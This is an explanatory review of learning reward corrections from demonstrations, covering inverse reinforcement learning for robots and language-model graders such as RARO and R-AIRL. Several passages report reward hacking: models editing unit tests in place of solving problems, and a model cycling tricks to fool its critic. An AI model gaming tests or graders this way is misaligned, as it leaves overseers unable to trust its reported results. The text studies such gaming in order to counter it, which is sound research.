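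Jiang and colleagues' motorway simulation provides more relevant evidence because they varied how much the reward left out. In one test, the reward penalised only crashes, and people supplied 500 corrections. The agent trained on both learned to overtake at high speed, which the reward alone never produced, and crashed in 22% of episodes. An agent that cloned the corrections without using the reward crashed in 41%. In simulated tests, replacing up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions did little harm.

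### Would IRL do as well on the same rewards?

None of these studies settles whether demonstrations would have repaired the same faulty rewards equally well. Hatgis-Kessell, Laidlaw, Gajcin, Jiang and their colleagues did not compare their methods with IRL. Cao and colleagues come closest, but they used IRL to supply one of the starting rewards for comparisons to improve, not as a competing method. That is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of data, but it doesn't show which works better alone.

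IRL resembles learning from comparisons, because it in effect treats the demonstration as the winner of every comparison with the agent's behavior, as the automatic labels in the Atari experiments did. If the agent is trained while the reward is being fitted and it parks on the on-ramp, IRL lowers the reward for parking there, even though no demonstration shows a parked car. Treating the demonstration as the winner is correct only while the experts do better than the agent.

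The difference appears if the delivery robot discovers a third route that takes 5 minutes and avoids the flowers. People would prefer this route to route B, but a flexible reward network fitted to the recordings could lower its reward because no expert ever took it. With a correction limited to a flower-bed penalty, the new route would score −5, higher than both of the others.

With comparisons, someone has to see each exploit happen before correcting it. This does little harm in a simulator, but it may be unacceptable with real patients. Demonstrations can at least provide evidence about good behaviour before the agent has acted.

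A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. The glucose and traffic tasks already come with a few demonstrations, which are used to train the reference policy. Researchers could start from the same faulty reward, use these demonstrations to fit a correction term by maximum entropy IRL, and score new agents on the same true reward. They would also need to report how much human time each method takes, since recording a handful of demonstrations is very different from making several rounds of 361 or 1,521 comparisons.

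## Does reward learning from demonstrations work for language models?

Developers of language models also write rewards by hand. They have far more demonstrations than most roboticists, since expert text already exists on almost every subject. Several groups have applied IRL to that text. On some tasks, their learned rewards train a model nearly as well as a checker that grades answers correctly. But the groups have mostly used these rewards on tasks that have no checker, and rarely to correct a faulty one.

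### Graders as hand-written rewards

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the current state and action determine the next state.

A grader usually scores the finished response. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with a stored one. For code, it runs unit tests, short programs that call the model's code and compare the results with the expected ones. A format rule can require the model to put its final answer in a marked place. For essays, developers can write a grading scale and have a second language model apply it.

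Graders have the same kinds of faults as other hand-written rewards. An answer checker ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. A grading scale can put too much weight on tone. A model can manipulate unit tests if it can edit the files that contain them. Beigi and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues in which models modified the unit tests instead of solving the problem.

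Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly in 10% of attempts, while editing the tests always works. Honest attempts then get an average reward of 0.1 and cheating gets 1, so training would encourage cheating. For honest attempts to get the higher average reward, a correction has to penalise editing the tests by more than 0.9. Expert solutions could supply the evidence for such a penalty, because experts asked to write a program don't normally rewrite the tests.

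### From fine-tuning to IRL

The usual way to learn from expert text is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to assign high probability to each next token in that text. This is a form of cloning and has the same weakness. The model learns to continue expert text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any it was trained on.

SFT turns out to be a special case of one kind of IRL, as Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability an expert gives to token a after text s implies a reward:

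r = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′),

where V(s) is the long-term value of the text so far and s′ is the text with the new token added. SFT fits π but leaves V completely open. Changing V amounts to potential-based shaping, so an SFT model is compatible with a whole family of rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues fit π and V together by minimising, over the expert text, the average of

λr² − log π(a|s).

The second term is the ordinary SFT loss. The first discourages large implied rewards, which ties the probability of each token to the change in value that follows it. Setting λ to zero gives SFT again. The method reformulates an earlier algorithm called IQLearn. It can run on a fixed set of texts without generating new text. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT.

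They tested it on T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using summarisation, English-to-German translation and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It performed slightly better than SFT on the tasks and produced more varied responses. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from a model already trained with SFT, and they found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

The learned rewards were less convincing. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's total learned reward and its score on the task, using a version of the method that also learns from the model's own responses. The correlation was 0.64 with one standard summarisation score and 0.43 with the translation scores, but only 0.17 with getting the right answer on GSM8K. The summarisation and translation scores measure overlap with a reference text, so those correlations mainly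 show that the reward is higher for writing that resembles the experts'. Of these tasks, only GSM8K measures correctness. The researchers suggest that accuracy is harder to learn because it depends only on the final number, while the learned reward adds up over the whole response. With a correlation this weak, a model could raise its reward a long way without getting more answers right.

### Training a critic to recognise the expert

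*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the wider attempt to treat alignment as an IRL problem. Their own method, in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), learns from demonstrations. According to later researchers, Sun and van der Schaar showed that a classifier trained by IRL works well for picking the best of several responses, but they did not train the classifier and the model against each other.

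Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did so with a method called RARO. Like Beigi and colleagues, they use the version of the maximum entropy model that starts from the untrained language model's probabilities, so each reward update again compares the experts' answers with the model's own. The basic algorithm follows from this:

1. Take a batch of questions with expert answers.
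2. Have the model reason about the same questions and answer them.
3. Adjust the reward to score the expert answers higher and the model's answers lower.
4. Train the model on this reward, with a penalty for moving far from the untrained model.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

In step 4 the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

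The reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that reasons about an answer before deciding whether an expert or the model being trained wrote it. Training was unstable when the critic judged answers one at a time, because it was reduced to guessing as the model improved. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic both answers and let it pick the expert's or declare a tie. On maths problems, the critic earns 1 for picking correctly, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it should pick only when it is more than 55% sure. The model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. After about 150 training steps, the critic was declaring ties about 70% of the time.

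Cai and colleagues report that the model also learned to exploit the critic that graded it. The model cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. To counter this, they added a *replay buffer*, a store of all past answers that supplies half of the critic's training comparisons. Without the buffer, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie.

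### How close does this come to a real checker?

RARO's tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. The second task, DeepMath, contains about 103,000 maths problems. In the third, the model writes a poem from a short description. About 40,000 published poems served as demonstrations, and GPT-5 judged the model's poems.

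| Task and model size | SFT | Best rival without a checker | RARO | Trained with a correct checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.7% (SFT) | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 5.9% | 5.9% (SFT) | 25.0% | – |

The best rival on DeepMath rewards the model for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable.

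These are good results, but the DeepMath demonstrations contain only final answers, because Cai and colleagues removed the worked solutions from the dataset. Most people would not call a final answer a demonstration. The critic sees the correct answer beside the model's, so its task is close to checking whether the two match. An ordinary checker could do this too, and the table suggests it would do better.

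However, the critic learned more than how to match an answer key. Cai and colleagues also ran knockout tournaments in which the critic compared the model's answers with one another, without seeing an expert answer. Choosing among 16 answers this way raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Poetry is the better test of the method's purpose because no checker exists for it, but the evidence there is also the weakest. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem a quarter of the time, and human readers may judge differently. The rewards also oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues are unsure how much of this is harmful instability and how much occurs because many styles of poem are equally good. They add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that nobody has yet extracted a stable set of criteria from it. The critic would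 therefore be of little use to a designer who wanted a reward to inspect or reuse.

Training a critic was fairly cheap per step, taking 15% to 32% longer than training with a checker, but it needed more steps.

### When the reward learns style

A critic trained to separate experts from the model will use any difference that works. Suppose 95% of expert answers are correct and 60% of the model's are. Experts also restate the question before answering 80% of the time, while the model does so 20% of the time. If the two features are independent, the ideal critic's score adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

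| Feature | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ln(0.95/0.60) = +0.46 | ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08 |
| Restated question | ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39 | ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 |

A wrong answer that restates the question scores −0.69, higher than the −0.93 for a correct answer that doesn't, so the model would gain more from copying the experts' opening than from getting the answer right. Restating the question is a better clue than correctness to who wrote the answer, so the critic has made no error, and more demonstrations would only make it more confident.

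Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method, R-AIRL, around this problem. They changed what the critic has to separate:

- The positive examples are the expert's written-out reasoning, plus any of the model's attempts that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- The negative examples are the model's attempts that reach a different answer, plus copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted.

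For GSM8K, a program inserted the errors by changing numbers, flipping plus and minus signs, or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For the other tasks, a language model wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options.

In the example above, suppose the positives and the negatives are each half expert text and half model text. Half of each set then restates the question, so the critic has to use correctness instead of this feature to tell the sets apart. If the mix becomes unbalanced, some of the reward for style returns. For example, if the problems are so hard that only 10% of the positives come from the model, 74% of the positives restate the question, compared with 50% of the negatives.

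Fanconi and colleagues tested each part of this defence on a 3-billion-parameter model with GSM8K:

| What the critic learned to separate | Model's accuracy | How often a correct response outscores an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| Expert text from model text | 31% | 62% |
| Matching from non-matching answers | 56% | 77% |
| The same, with corrupted expert text | 56% | 85% |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54 over the three versions. With all the corruptions, the reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, so the reward had been using style as a shortcut, and the corruptions removed much of that effect. But all the improvement in accuracy came from comparing final answers, as an answer checker does. The corrupted text made the reward better at ranking responses but didn't make the trained model more accurate.

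This limits the defence to tasks with a short final answer that a program can compare with the expert's, which excludes writing poems or legal opinions. A developer who has such an answer could usually write a checker instead.

### How well the defended reward trains a model

With the defence in place, Fanconi and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, medical exam questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They got the steadiest results by scoring only the last token of each response. On GSM8K, this beat SFT by about 14 to 16 percentage points on every model and came within about 3 points of training with a correct checker. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for SFT and 89.0% with the checker.

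On the other two tasks, the learned reward beat SFT by at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the learned reward than with SFT on both. The GSM8K demonstrations came from people and the others from language models, but the experiments don't show whether that explains the larger gap on GSM8K.

The researchers had also hoped to score every step of the reasoning, which a checker that uses only the final answer can't do. When they rewarded every token, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 38.4%, far below its accuracy with SFT. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. The researchers attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which give the model many small errors to exploit instead of one.

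The same reward was safer for choosing among finished responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and scoring method. Rewards learned on one task or model also helped select responses from another. This is a milder test than training, because the choice is limited to 16 responses that were not optimized to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

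Fanconi and colleagues also checked whether a sharp drop in reward marks where reasoning goes wrong. They inserted one arithmetic error into correct solutions, and in the best case the drop fell close to the error 86% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. But they had trained the critic on inserted errors of nearly the same kind, so it might do less well on mistakes that models make on their own.

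### Filtering the reward or limiting its features

Reward models trained on human comparisons similarly tend to overrate long answers and surface style. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to keep the information that predicts which answer people preferred and discard other information about the text. They also penalise responses whose internal representations lie far from those of the SFT model's responses, because responses that exploited the reward did so across the four language models and 15 datasets they examined.

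The filter would probably not work for demonstrations. It discards whatever doesn't predict the label, so it can remove irrelevant style from comparisons, where the label is a person's preference. But in demonstrations the label is who wrote the text, and style predicts that very well, so the filter would keep it. The penalty on outliers looks more promising, although it would also discourage good but unusual answers.

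Another option is to limit what the reward can measure. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, which trains a small discriminator on a short list of properties of the whole response. It reports improvements for models with and without prior SFT. A designer could leave length off such a list, or check its weight to see how much the reward depends on it. But the list has to include something close to correctness. Otherwise the reward will rely on whatever else distinguishes experts, much as the delivery robot's reward for minutes went wrong when its features left out flower beds.

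### Replacing a grader is not the same as repairing one

None of these experiments starts with a faulty grader and corrects it using demonstrations. Cai et al. and Fanconi et al. remove the checker, learn a substitute and judge it by how closely it approaches the correct checker. Beigi et al. do start from a model trained on a flawed reward, but their repair depends on labelled examples of reward hacking.

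The closest match in form is a pair of methods from 2025, by Ye and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, that Fanconi and colleagues discuss. Both add a discriminator's reward to the checker's:

R_total = R_checker + R_learned.

The discriminator is meant to give the model an additional training signal, although adding its score to the checker's looks like adding a correction term to a hand-written reward. It learns to separate teacher from model without taking the checker's score into account. A proper correction term would be fitted so that its sum with the hand-written reward explains what the experts do.

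For the edited unit tests, even the simple sum might work at first. Suppose the model edits the tests in 30% of attempts and experts do so in 0.1%. The ideal critic then gives editing a score of ln(0.001/0.30) = −5.7, a much larger penalty than the 0.9 needed to outweigh the gain from cheating. But if the model's rate falls to 0.1%, it matches the experts' rate and the score becomes zero. Training a new model on the tests plus this final critic would then reward editing the tests again. A replay buffer would help here too. If half of the model's examples come from the early attempts, about 15% of all its examples still show edited tests, and the score stays near −5.0.

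RARO's critic receives the final answer but none of the reasoning, so it would not detect that a model had changed the test file before submitting ordinary-looking code. Giving the critic the full record of the model's actions would reveal the edit, but it would also reveal all the harmless differences between how a model and a programmer work, and the critic could learn to penalise those too.
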